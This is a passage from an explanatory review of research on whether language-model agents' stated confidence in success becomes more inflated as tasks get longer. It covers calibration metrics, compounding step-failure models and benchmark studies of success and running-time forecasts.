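# Does language-model agents' overconfidence grow with task length?

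## What overconfidence means for an agent, and how task length is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling tools such as a file editor, a command line or a search engine and reading the results. A user can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed. Its overconfidence is the amount by which these estimates exceed its actual success rate. People now give agents work that would take a person hours or days, so it matters whether overconfidence grows with task length.

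Overconfidence is well documented. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found it in every model they tested, and Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, reported it for three newer models. Whether it grows with task length is much less settled, and the answer depends on how researchers measure length, when they ask for the confidence estimate and which runs they compare. Both groups studied agents fixing software bugs, but Barkan and colleagues saw the confidence of Claude Sonnet models rise during the work, while Kaddour and colleagues saw average confidence fall in all three of their models.

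### Runs, steps and self-estimates

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from the instruction to the final answer. Research papers often call this a "trajectory". Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, write a run as a starting state followed by pairs of actions and observations (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on). Each pair is a step, usually a tool call and its result. Studies count steps differently. Barkan and colleagues count tool calls, whereas Kaddour and colleagues count tool calls and turns of reasoning together, so thirty steps in one study may not be the same amount of work as thirty in the other.

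Verified success is judged by tests, a known answer or the environment, not by the agent itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, attaches an automatic scorer to each of its tasks. When the score is continuous, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance and counts anything below it as failure. Verified success still depends on the check used. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents' results drop substantially when the scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. A stricter check therefore widens the overconfidence gap even if the agent's estimates stay the same.

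A self-estimate is the probability of success that a model outputs for its own attempt, or for an attempt by another agent running on the same model. Kaddour and colleagues write it as P(agent_M succeeds on t | I), where M is the model, t the task and I the information available at the time of the estimate. That information may be the task description alone, half of a run or a finished piece of code, so two self-estimates for the same run can reasonably differ if they are based on different information.

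The self-estimate covers the whole run. An agent can also give a confidence for a single step, such as the chance that a particular command is right, but this is a different quantity because an agent that retries a failed command may still finish the task.

### The overconfidence gap, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose that an agent attempts ten tasks and, before each, states one of three probabilities. The numbers are invented.

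| Stated probability | Runs | Successes | Success rate | Stated minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | +0.47 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | +0.70 |

The overconfidence gap is the mean self-estimate minus the verified success rate. The mean estimate in the table is 0.81 and the success rate is 0.40, so the gap is +0.41. A negative gap would mean the agent was underconfident.

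Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average distance between stated probability and success rate after the estimates have been sorted into bins. Each row of the table can serve as a bin. Weighting the distances by each row's share of the runs gives 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.21 = 0.41, which equals the gap because the agent was too optimistic in every row. The two measures differ when the agent is too optimistic in some rows and too pessimistic in others. If the agent had stated 0.41 less each time, the gap would be zero, but the ECE would still be 0.21, because the estimates would be too low for its best runs and too high for its worst.

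ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a rise in ECE alone is not evidence of growing overconfidence. ECE also depends on the bins, and Lin and colleagues note that the number of bins, and whether they have equal width or equal size, can change which of two methods scores better.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. An estimate of 0.9 adds 0.01 if the run succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The average over the ten runs is 0.363. Lower is better, so this agent does worse than a forecaster with no information who answers 0.5 every time, which would score 0.25.

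Lin and colleagues use a standard decomposition from the statistician Allan Murphy. It splits the Brier score into a penalty for miscalibration (0.221 here), a credit for separating likely successes from likely failures (0.098) and a third term equal to the success rate times the failure rate (0.240). The score is the penalty minus the credit plus the third term. The third term is largest when half the runs succeed and shrinks towards zero when nearly all fail, so the Brier score can improve on very long tasks simply because success there is rare.

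AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen successful run received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The successful run has the higher estimate in 18 pairs, the failed run does in one, and five are ties, so the AUROC is 20.5/24, or 0.85.

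So the agent ranks its runs well but is far too optimistic, since its estimates imply about eight successes in ten and it gets four. Subtracting 0.41 from every estimate would remove the gap and leave the AUROC at 0.85, because the order of the runs would not change. Conversely, an agent that gave every run an estimate of 0.4 would have a gap of zero, an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, but an AUROC of 0.5. Its estimates would predict how many of the ten tasks will get done but would not help in choosing which ones a person should check.

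In METR's results, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Answering "about one half" for every task would be close to calibrated, but it would not discriminate between these tasks and so would miss most of what a good forecaster could have predicted.

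### Four measures of length

The most direct measure of task length is the number of steps the agent takes. Logs contain it, and it tracks how many chances the agent had to go wrong or recover. But nobody knows the count until the run is over. At the start there is at most a budget, such as the 70 tool calls Barkan and colleagues allowed for each software task.

Elapsed time is the clock time from the instruction to the final answer. Kaddour and colleagues, for example, studied runs of up to roughly 15 minutes. Elapsed time depends on things that have little to do with the task, such as server speed. METR does not publish how long its agents take because the time varies so much with the provider and the exact set-up.

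Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is based on human time. The researchers timed professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempted the tasks, and took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the length of each task. Examples include picking out a shell script in a list of four files (3 seconds), fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies with custom graphics-processor code (8 hours).

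They then fitted a curve to each agent's results, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the probability of success, t the human time of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted for that agent. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. On such a curve, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on five-hour tasks.

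METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace at a 50% success rate. People often misread it as how long an agent can work alone, but METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

Human time does not depend on what the agent does, but it is a rough measure. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a code base's regular maintainers to fix the same issues. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of METR's 228 tasks had no usable human timing, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between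 people would move METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Difficulty for an AI also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's model with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute task to a 30-minute one therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A study of overconfidence that used only tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would cover a wide range of lengths but little range of difficulty.

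Long tasks have also been scarce. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It still marked measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A further update in November 2026 added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

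The last measure is the number of subgoals, meaning parts of a task that someone could check separately. The count varies with who divides up the task and whether the parts depend on one another. METR regards a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Debugging a complex system is a single long task because each repair exposes a new problem. Two tasks with the same number of subgoals may therefore differ in whether their parts can be done separately.

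These measures can rank two runs of the same task differently. In an invented example, the task is to find out why a website shows old prices, fix the fault and get the tests to pass, which would take an engineer new to the code four hours. One agent goes straight to the faulty file and finishes in 9 steps, but it runs the full test suite, so the run takes half an hour. Another follows two false leads and needs 60 steps, but it runs only the relevant tests and finishes in 12 minutes. The second run is more than six times as long in steps but less than half as long in minutes. The human time (four hours) and the number of subgoals (three) are the same for both.

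The time a human needs for a task and its number of subgoals are the same whichever agent attempts it. Steps and elapsed time vary from run to run, and a struggling agent often uses more of both, so grouping runs by step count can partly separate them by how badly they went.

### Comparing tasks and following a run

Overconfidence could grow with length in two senses. The gap could be larger on long tasks than on short ones, which researchers test by grouping tasks by length and computing a gap for each group. The gap could also grow as a single run proceeds, which researchers can test only with several estimates from the same run.

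Overconfidence can grow with task length without growing during a run, and vice versa. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of short tasks and 30% of long ones, and always puts its chance of success at 0.9. Its estimate is too high by 0.1 on short tasks and by 0.6 on long ones, but this gap doesn't change during a run. A second agent with the same success rates might start with accurate estimates, 0.8 and 0.3, and raise them by 0.15 over each run. Its gap would grow from zero to 0.15 during a run, on short and long tasks alike.

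The two comparisons also differ in what can change the gap. Between groups of tasks, both the estimates and the success rate can change, so the gap may widen only because success becomes rarer. In a fixed set of runs, the final outcomes are the same no matter when the agent is asked for an estimate, so any change in the gap comes from the estimates. This no longer holds if runs drop out of the set. Runs that ended at step 25 are missing at step 40, and the remaining runs may have a different success rate (the survivor effect). Lin and colleagues therefore define calibration at each checkpoint over the runs that reach it. Researchers can also place an estimate by step index or by normalised progress, the share of the finished run, and that choice is one source of conflicting results.

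Researchers collect agents' estimates at three points. Before the run, the agent has the task and may be allowed to look around. Kaddour and colleagues let it read the code but not change or execute anything. There are no steps to count yet, so human time and subgoals are the natural measures of length. During the run, Barkan and colleagues asked for an estimate after every tool call. Kaddour and colleagues took estimates at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps, which they could identify only once they knew the run's final length.

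After the run, an agent can judge the finished result. Barkan and colleagues had the agent reflect on the answer it had just submitted. Kaddour and colleagues gave the task description and the changed code to another agent on the same model. Many agents also end a run with a completion report, a statement that the work is done. This report gives no probability, but it can be checked in much the same way, by comparing the share of runs reported as complete with the share that pass verification.

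## What probability theory predicts as a task gets longer

An agent stays calibrated on longer tasks only if its estimated chance of success falls as fast as its actual success rate. Probability theory predicts how fast the success rate falls, given the agent's chance of getting past each step and some assumptions about how the steps are connected.

### Multiplying the chances of surviving each step

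Suppose that a run has T steps and succeeds only if all of them do. Let q₁ be the chance that the first step succeeds, q₂ the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on up to q_T. The probability that the whole run succeeds, called its reliability R, is

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

This is the chain rule of probability. Lin and colleagues note that it is exact however strongly the steps depend on one another, because each factor is the probability of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. The chance of failing at a step after getting through all the previous ones is 1 − q, known in survival analysis as the hazard.

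If the hazard is the same at every step, the formula becomes R = q^T, where q is the probability of surviving each step. An agent with a q of 0.95 completes 60% of ten-step tasks and 8% of fifty-step tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the length at which success drops to a chosen level s as ln(s)/ln(q). Success falls to one half after about 14 steps when q is 0.95, 69 steps when it is 0.99 and 693 steps when it is 0.999. Because feasible length is so sensitive to step reliability, a small misjudgement of that reliability can become a large misjudgement about a long task.

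The calculation assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every step and that one failed step makes the whole run fail. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions for illustration and say that real models violate them.

### Two overconfident agents

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps and always puts its chance of finishing at 80% would be underconfident by 15 percentage points on a one-step task. Its estimate would be about right at four steps, 20 points too high at ten and 72 points too high at fifty. Because the estimate stays fixed, the gap grows by exactly as much as the success rate falls, and it levels off near 80 points once the success rate is close to zero.

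A second agent does lower its estimate on longer tasks, but it assumes a 97% success rate per step when the true rate is 95%.

| Steps | Estimate (0.97^T) | Actual success (0.95^T) | Gap | Estimate divided by actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | +0.02 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.60 | +0.14 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.28 | +0.19 | 1.68 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.08 | +0.14 | 2.83 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.006 | +0.04 | 8.03 |

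The gap peaks at 25 steps and then shrinks, because both numbers approach zero. So even though the agent makes the same mistake at every length, researchers would find that overconfidence grows if they compared 10-step tasks with 25-step tasks, falls if they compared 25 steps with 100, and stays the same if they compared 10 steps with 50.

The ratio of estimated to actual success keeps growing, by about 2% with each added step. At 100 steps, someone relying on the estimates would expect one success in 21 attempts but get one in 169. This ratio matters more than the small absolute gap of 0.04 to someone deciding whether to hand over a long task. A shrinking gap on very long tasks is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless the success rate is still well above zero.

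### When agents recover

Real agents retry failed commands and undo bad edits, so a failed step need not end the run. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of going off track at each step while it is on track, and a 20% chance of getting back on track at each step while it is off. Its chance of being on track at the end is 0.81 after 10 steps and 0.80 after 50, and stays there for longer tasks. An agent that always reports 80% confidence would then be almost perfectly calibrated on average at both lengths, although its rate of new errors is the same as before.

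Agents cannot recover from some mistakes. If 2% of the steps an agent takes while off track make success impossible, its success rate is still 0.80 at 10 steps but falls to 0.68 at 50 and 0.57 at 100. Success again declines with length, but much more slowly than in the simple product. How much the gap should grow therefore depends heavily on how often agents recover.

Tran-Truong and Le (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, give a general version of this model. They describe a run as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Two states, success and fatal failure, end the run, and the others represent work in progress. They estimate the probabilities by counting moves between states in logs. On seven controlled test systems, the fitted chains matched the share of unseen runs that had succeeded by each step to within 0.053. Tran-Truong and Le have not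 yet validated the method on raw logs from standard agent benchmarks.

Recovering from failures also takes extra steps. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A longer step budget can then raise success on a given task, even though tasks that require more steps are harder to finish.

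Measurements suggest that agents recover from mistakes often enough to make the simple formula inaccurate, but too rarely to cancel the effect of length. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and had people mark the first mistake in each. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. *When to Intervene?* (2026) covers 727 runs with errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. The last two figures are close, so recovering from one error seems to help little if another remains.

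An agent can completely undo an error and still fail because it has too few steps left. Lin and colleagues ran agents on ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents do chores through text commands, with a limit of 50 steps. The simulator includes an expert planner that can calculate how many steps remain. In about 60% of the runs that contained an error, the number of remaining steps returned to what it was before the error. Yet only 10% of such runs succeeded with Qwen3.5-9B and 8% with Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps the agents used to undo the damage. For these two small models with a fixed step limit, the assumption that one error ruins the run is a fair approximation.

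### Whether the hazard stays constant

The constant-hazard assumption has mixed support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports 10,664 runs and compares three curves for the decline in success. The constant-hazard curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success tended to stay high up to some length and then drop sharply.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, reports that some models' success rates fell faster than compounding predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% (0.758 to the fourth power) on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2%. The average over all ten models fell more slowly than predicted, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, compared with a predicted 34%.

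An agent's average success rate can fall slowly as tasks get longer, even when each task has a constant chance of failure per step. Suppose an agent completes each step with probability 0.99 on half its tasks and 0.91 on the other half, for an average of 0.95. It then completes 65% of ten-step tasks and 31% of fifty-step tasks. If the probability were 0.95 on every task, it would complete 60% and 8%. Nearly all the successes on the fifty-step tasks come from the easier half.

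This mixture can even turn overconfidence into underconfidence as tasks get longer. An agent that assumed a 97% chance of success at every step would be overconfident by 0.09 at ten steps and underconfident by 0.09 at fifty, even though it always overestimates its average success rate per step.

A constant hazard also fails to fit METR's time horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent faces the same risk of failure in each minute a human would need for the task. The 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, is then a half-life, and the 80% horizon should be about a third as long. Kwa and colleagues measured a ratio closer to a fifth, so success starts to fall on shorter tasks than a constant hazard would predict. Ord later concluded that the hazard declines as a task goes on.

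Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that a success curve cannot establish how the hazard changes within a task. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce METR's fitted curve exactly. Hazards that rise within each task can also produce it. Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks to distinguish between these possibilities. For five leading models in METR's earlier data, the results counted against a hazard that stays level or falls. These results rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and in METR's later data they varied with how the human times were obtained.

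### Why calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

An agent's step confidences are calibrated if they match how often the steps succeed, so that 80% of the steps given a confidence of 0.8 succeed. Using an example with two steps and one fair coin, Lin and colleagues prove that multiplying calibrated step confidences does not always give a calibrated estimate of the probability that the whole run succeeds.

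Suppose a run has two steps, and both succeed if a coin lands heads and fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product of the two confidences is 0.25, but the run succeeds half the time. Now suppose the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails. The confidences are still perfectly calibrated and their product is still 0.25, but the run never succeeds.

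For two steps with average success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact relation is

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. It is +1 in the first version of the coin example and −1 in the second. When ρ is zero, the product is correct.

A task with more steps has more room for error. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, the success rate for the whole run can be anywhere from 50%, if every failure falls in a different run, to 95%, if all the failures fall in the same runs. Multiplying the ten rates, which assumes that the steps fail independently, gives 60%, near the bottom of that range.

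One way around the problem is to count a step as successful only if the run can still be completed after it. Reliability then equals, by definition, the product of each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps succeeded. But nobody can observe this kind of success during the run, and estimating it is as hard as estimating the run's outcome.

### Positive dependence makes the product too low

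Lin and colleagues also give a bound for runs of any length, again assuming that one failed step ruins the run. For each step after the first, take the absolute difference between its success rate in runs with no earlier failure and its success rate in all runs. The true reliability differs from the product of the average step success rates by at most the sum of these differences. If the two rates are equal at every step, the product is exact.

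The bound becomes less useful as runs get longer, because runs without an earlier failure become rare and even a weak correlation can then have a large effect. With a 90% chance of success at each of 20 steps, a correlation of about 0.13 pushes the bound above 1, where it rules nothing out. At any length, though, the product is too low if steps go better after an error-free start.

There are good reasons to expect that pattern. An agent that has made no mistakes in ten steps is probably on one of its easier tasks. Mistakes also lead to further mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong.

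Sinha and colleagues showed by experiment that earlier errors are one cause of lower accuracy in later steps. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked for a running total as new words came in. When they planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy fell, even in larger models. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. Because the effect lowers accuracy only in runs that already contain an error, the chance of an error-free run is higher than the average success rates of the steps suggest.

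Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld to measure how strongly success at each step was associated with having made no earlier errors. They ran Qwen3.5-9B 512 times on 134 household tasks and counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen the planner's remaining plan. Multiplying the average step success rates gave a 49% chance of no error in the first 20 steps, but the actual rate was 62%. For the first 50 steps, the predicted rate was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

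The underlying correlation was only 0.079 over all runs and 0.035 among repeated attempts at the same task, so differences in difficulty between tasks probably account for much of the correlation over all runs. The correlation also depends on what counts as a correct step. When only steps that made progress counted, it rose to 0.395 among repeated attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.265 by that stricter standard and indistinguishable from zero by the looser one.

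An agent that multiplied accurate average step success rates would therefore tend to be underconfident about long runs. Positive dependence between steps cannot by itself explain a large overestimate, such as those Lin and colleagues found late in the same ALFWorld runs. An agent that overestimates this much either is too confident about individual steps or does not combine its step confidences in a way that accounts for the number of steps.

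A smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how much overconfidence in individual steps can contribute to overestimating success on a whole task. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to answer chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as successful only if all four answers were right. On 150 chains of school mathematics problems in a shared conversation, the product of the model's stated confidences averaged 0.84, while the product of its actual success rates was 0.37. Step overconfidence therefore added 0.47 to the estimate. The model got 42% of the chains entirely right, slightly more than the 37% expected if the answers were independent, so dependence between answers reduced the overestimate by 0.05. Four questions are far fewer than the steps of a typical agent task, and this was the only one of four conditions with a measurable correlation between answers.

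Even if an agent's confidence in each step is accurate, its overconfidence about the whole run can grow with length if the method of combining step confidences ignores the number of steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) scores a run by its last, lowest or average step confidence. If every step has an accurate confidence of 0.95, all three methods give 0.95 for a run of any length. When one failure ruins the run, that score is too high by 0.35 at ten steps and by 0.87 at fifty. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) likewise uses a model of a chain of subgoals to explain why confidence in the last step can systematically overstate the whole run's chance of success.

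### How fast stated confidence falls

An agent asked for its chance of finishing may give a number without estimating the steps at all, so none of this determines its answer. Between two task lengths, the overconfidence gap changes by the fall in success rate minus the fall in stated confidence. If the success rate drops from 0.60 at ten steps to 0.08 at fifty, the agent must lower its estimate by 0.52 to keep the gap the same. Finding out whether real agents lower their estimates that much requires measurement, starting with the forecasts they give before they begin work.

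## Forecasts made before the work starts

Before an agent starts work, it has only the task description and what its model learned in training about similar tasks. Its forecast can still reflect the task's length, since rebuilding a whole program is clearly a bigger job than renaming a file.

No published study appears to have sorted forecasts of success by human working time or number of steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) comes closest because it separates the effects of step number and difficulty, but its agents give their confidence at each step of a run, when they already know how the work is going. The evidence on forecasts instead comes from predictions of success on easier and harder tasks, and of running time on shorter and longer ones.

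### Single-step tasks as a baseline

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark in which the model must write a function that passes a set of tests. The model writes its answer all at once, without tools or a chance to run and correct the code.

Barkan and colleagues showed each problem to Llama, GPT and Claude models and told each model to predict, without solving the problem, whether it could solve it. They warned the model that it might have to solve the problem later and that a failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model answered with a percentage and attempted the problem in a separate session. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning in the models that have it, because a model could otherwise have worked out the solution first and then judged finished work instead of making a forecast.

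Every model's average forecast was higher than its success rate, although most models ranked the problems by likelihood of success better than chance. Overconfidence therefore appears even on single-step tasks, where errors cannot build up. Researchers who find a large gap between forecasts and success rates on long tasks need to measure how much of it would also appear on short ones.

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine Python problems in a row as contracts that paid a dollar for a correct solution and cost a dollar for a wrong one. They chose the problems so that each had a 50% chance of being one the model could solve. After each contract it accepted, the model learned whether it had succeeded. Average forecasts were still above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT 4.1's forecasts hardly moved, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell somewhat. The models mostly accepted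 a contract when their forecast was above some threshold and declined it otherwise, so their forecasts predict their choices.

Barkan and colleagues' bug-fixing experiment used 499 tasks from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark. All the models were overconfident again, including GPT 5.1 with its reasoning off, which was tested in both experiments. The paper shows the size of the overconfidence only in charts, without figures for individual models, so the firm result is that the models were overconfident on both benchmarks.

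Even exact figures would not isolate the effect of length. Suppose a model forecasts 85% on both benchmarks and succeeds on 60% of the Python problems and 45% of the bug fixes. Its gap grows from 25 points to 40, but the extra 15 points could come from unfamiliar code or stricter tests as easily as from the number of steps. The instructions also differed. For the bug fixes, the researchers told the agent that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, that its budget of tool calls was more than enough and that some tasks might be impossible for it. The agent had also seen the result of one tool call before its first estimate. Any of these differences could raise or lower the forecasts.

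### The same models on an easier and a harder benchmark

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) changed only the set of tasks, keeping the models, the request and the kind of work the same. Their agents typed commands in a terminal to configure systems, repair code and process data. The easier set was OpenThoughts-TBLite (TBLite), with 100 tasks, and the harder was Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89.

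Suvarna and colleagues compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further for terminal work. Each model received the task description but could not look at the files or run commands. It had to reply with a single number between 0 and 1 for its chance of success. The researchers asked five times for each task and averaged the answers, which removes much of the random variation in a single reply. They then measured the success rate from 32 attempts at each task, counting runs that ended in an error as failures.

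The table gives their success rates and overconfidence gaps. The average forecasts are the sum of the two, rounded to whole points.

| Model | Success, TBLite | Forecast, TBLite | Gap, TBLite | Success, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Forecast, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Gap, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 86% | 13 points | 62.3% | 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 77% | 22 points | 31.5% | 56% | 24 points |
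| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 80% | 38 points | 21.6% | 63% | 41 points |

All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder set by almost as much as their success rates fell. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points and its average forecast by about 22. For Qwen3.5-9B the falls were about 20 and 17 points, and for GLM-5.2 about 10 and 8. If the models had given the same forecast for every task, the gap between forecast and success rate would have grown much more, by 10 to 24 points.

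The ratio of forecast to actual success changed more. Qwen3.5-9B's average forecast was 80% on the easier set, where it succeeded in 42% of attempts, and 63% on the harder set, where it succeeded in 22%. It solved only 56% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in 32 attempts. Even if it had solved those tasks every time, its success rate would have been below its average forecast.

A model's forecast for a single task can be only loosely related to its ability. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success on the Terminal-Bench task token-auth-websocket, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, mlflow-register, the model with the higher forecast did succeed more often. GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times, while Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18% and succeeded once.

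On TBLite, all three models' forecasts had higher (worse) Brier scores than if each model had given its own overall success rate for every task. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 instead of about 0.20, Tmax-9B 0.30 instead of about 0.25, and Qwen3.5-9B 0.40 instead of about 0.24. The models' ability to tell easier tasks from harder ones did not make up for their optimism.

### How much weight a rise of two or three points can bear

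The gap grew for all three models, but the increase is small given that the two averages come from different sets of about 100 tasks each. If the gap on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between the averages would have a 95% margin of error of about nine points either way from the choice of tasks alone. The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all attempted the same tasks and two of them share a base model.

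The gap also depends on the harness, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the output. Suvarna and colleagues did not mention the harness when they asked for forecasts, so the forecasts could not account for it. In a separate test on TBLite with four harnesses, GLM-5.2's success rate ranged from 72.8% to 84.2%. Its average forecast was 86%, so its gap would range from about 2 to 13 points. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate ranged from 25.0% to 43.1%, which would put its gap between about 37 and 55 points.

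Faults in the tasks can have effects of a similar size. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, repaired the computer environments of the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.0, which according to Z.ai was enough on its own to raise Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. When a broken environment makes a correct solution fail, a reasonable forecast of success looks overconfident. Version 2.1 includes many such repairs, but the example shows that a change of a few points between benchmarks may not come from the model's judgement.

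### Whether the harder benchmark is also longer

Suvarna and colleagues describe Terminal-Bench 2.1 as harder than TBLite, not longer, but its tasks probably do take agents more time. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, present TBLite as a fast substitute for Terminal-Bench 2.0. *OpenThoughts-TBLite Evaluation Environment* (2026), part of the documentation for hermes-agent, software that runs both benchmarks, puts TBLite at 2.6 to 8 times faster than Terminal-Bench 2.0. It lists default time limits of 20 minutes per task for TBLite and 30 for Terminal-Bench.

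These figures describe version 2.0, but most of its tasks carried over to version 2.1. *Benchmarks as Software* lists 28 of the 89 tasks as revised in version 2.1. The changes addressed mismatches between instructions and tests, faulty environments, and tasks that had drifted since their creation. Nothing in that list suggests that the tasks became much shorter.

Elapsed time is a weak guide to task length, though, because agents often take longer when they are struggling. TBLite also contains some long tasks; *DataSense-Bench* (2026) used it with time limits from 5 minutes to an hour, depending on the task. No published human working times or step counts allow a direct comparison of the two sets.

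On a harder set of tasks that probably also take longer, forecasts fell nearly as much as success did, and the remaining difference is too small to attribute to length. The comparison also covers only part of the relevant range. The largest fall in success in *Blind Spots* was 24 points, whereas success fell 60 points between 12-minute and five-hour tasks in the earlier example of an agent with a one-hour time horizon.

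A better test would take tasks with known human completion times, group them by length and ask the agent for a forecast before each attempt. Kaddour and colleagues collected such forecasts for software bugs, but their data lack a wide range of task lengths with the kind of work held constant.

### Forecasts of running time

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured forecasts of running time over a much wider range of task lengths. Its 222 tasks come from 18 benchmarks and vary from answering multiple-choice science questions to rebuilding programs and training models. It tested Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness.

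The researchers gave each agent the task description and asked how many minutes it would need. In a separate session, the agent did the task with no time limit and decided when to stop. A timer outside its working environment recorded how long it took.

Sol overestimated its running time in 83% of its forecasts, Astra in 66% and Fable 5.1 in 63%. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, while the median running times were 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable 5.1. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable 5.1, whether too long or too short.

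The agents in *AgentTime* overestimate how long their tasks will take, so the optimism of success forecasts does not extend to forecasts of time. People tend to make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite a 1994 study of it by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross.

### Time forecasts on shorter and longer tasks

To see how forecasts change with length, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted the line

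log(forecast) = α + β log(running time)

for each agent. If β is 1, forecasts grow in proportion to running time, and an agent that overestimates by a factor of two does so at every length. If β is 0, the forecast is the same for every task. A value between 0 and 1 means that the overestimate shrinks on longer tasks and may turn into an underestimate.

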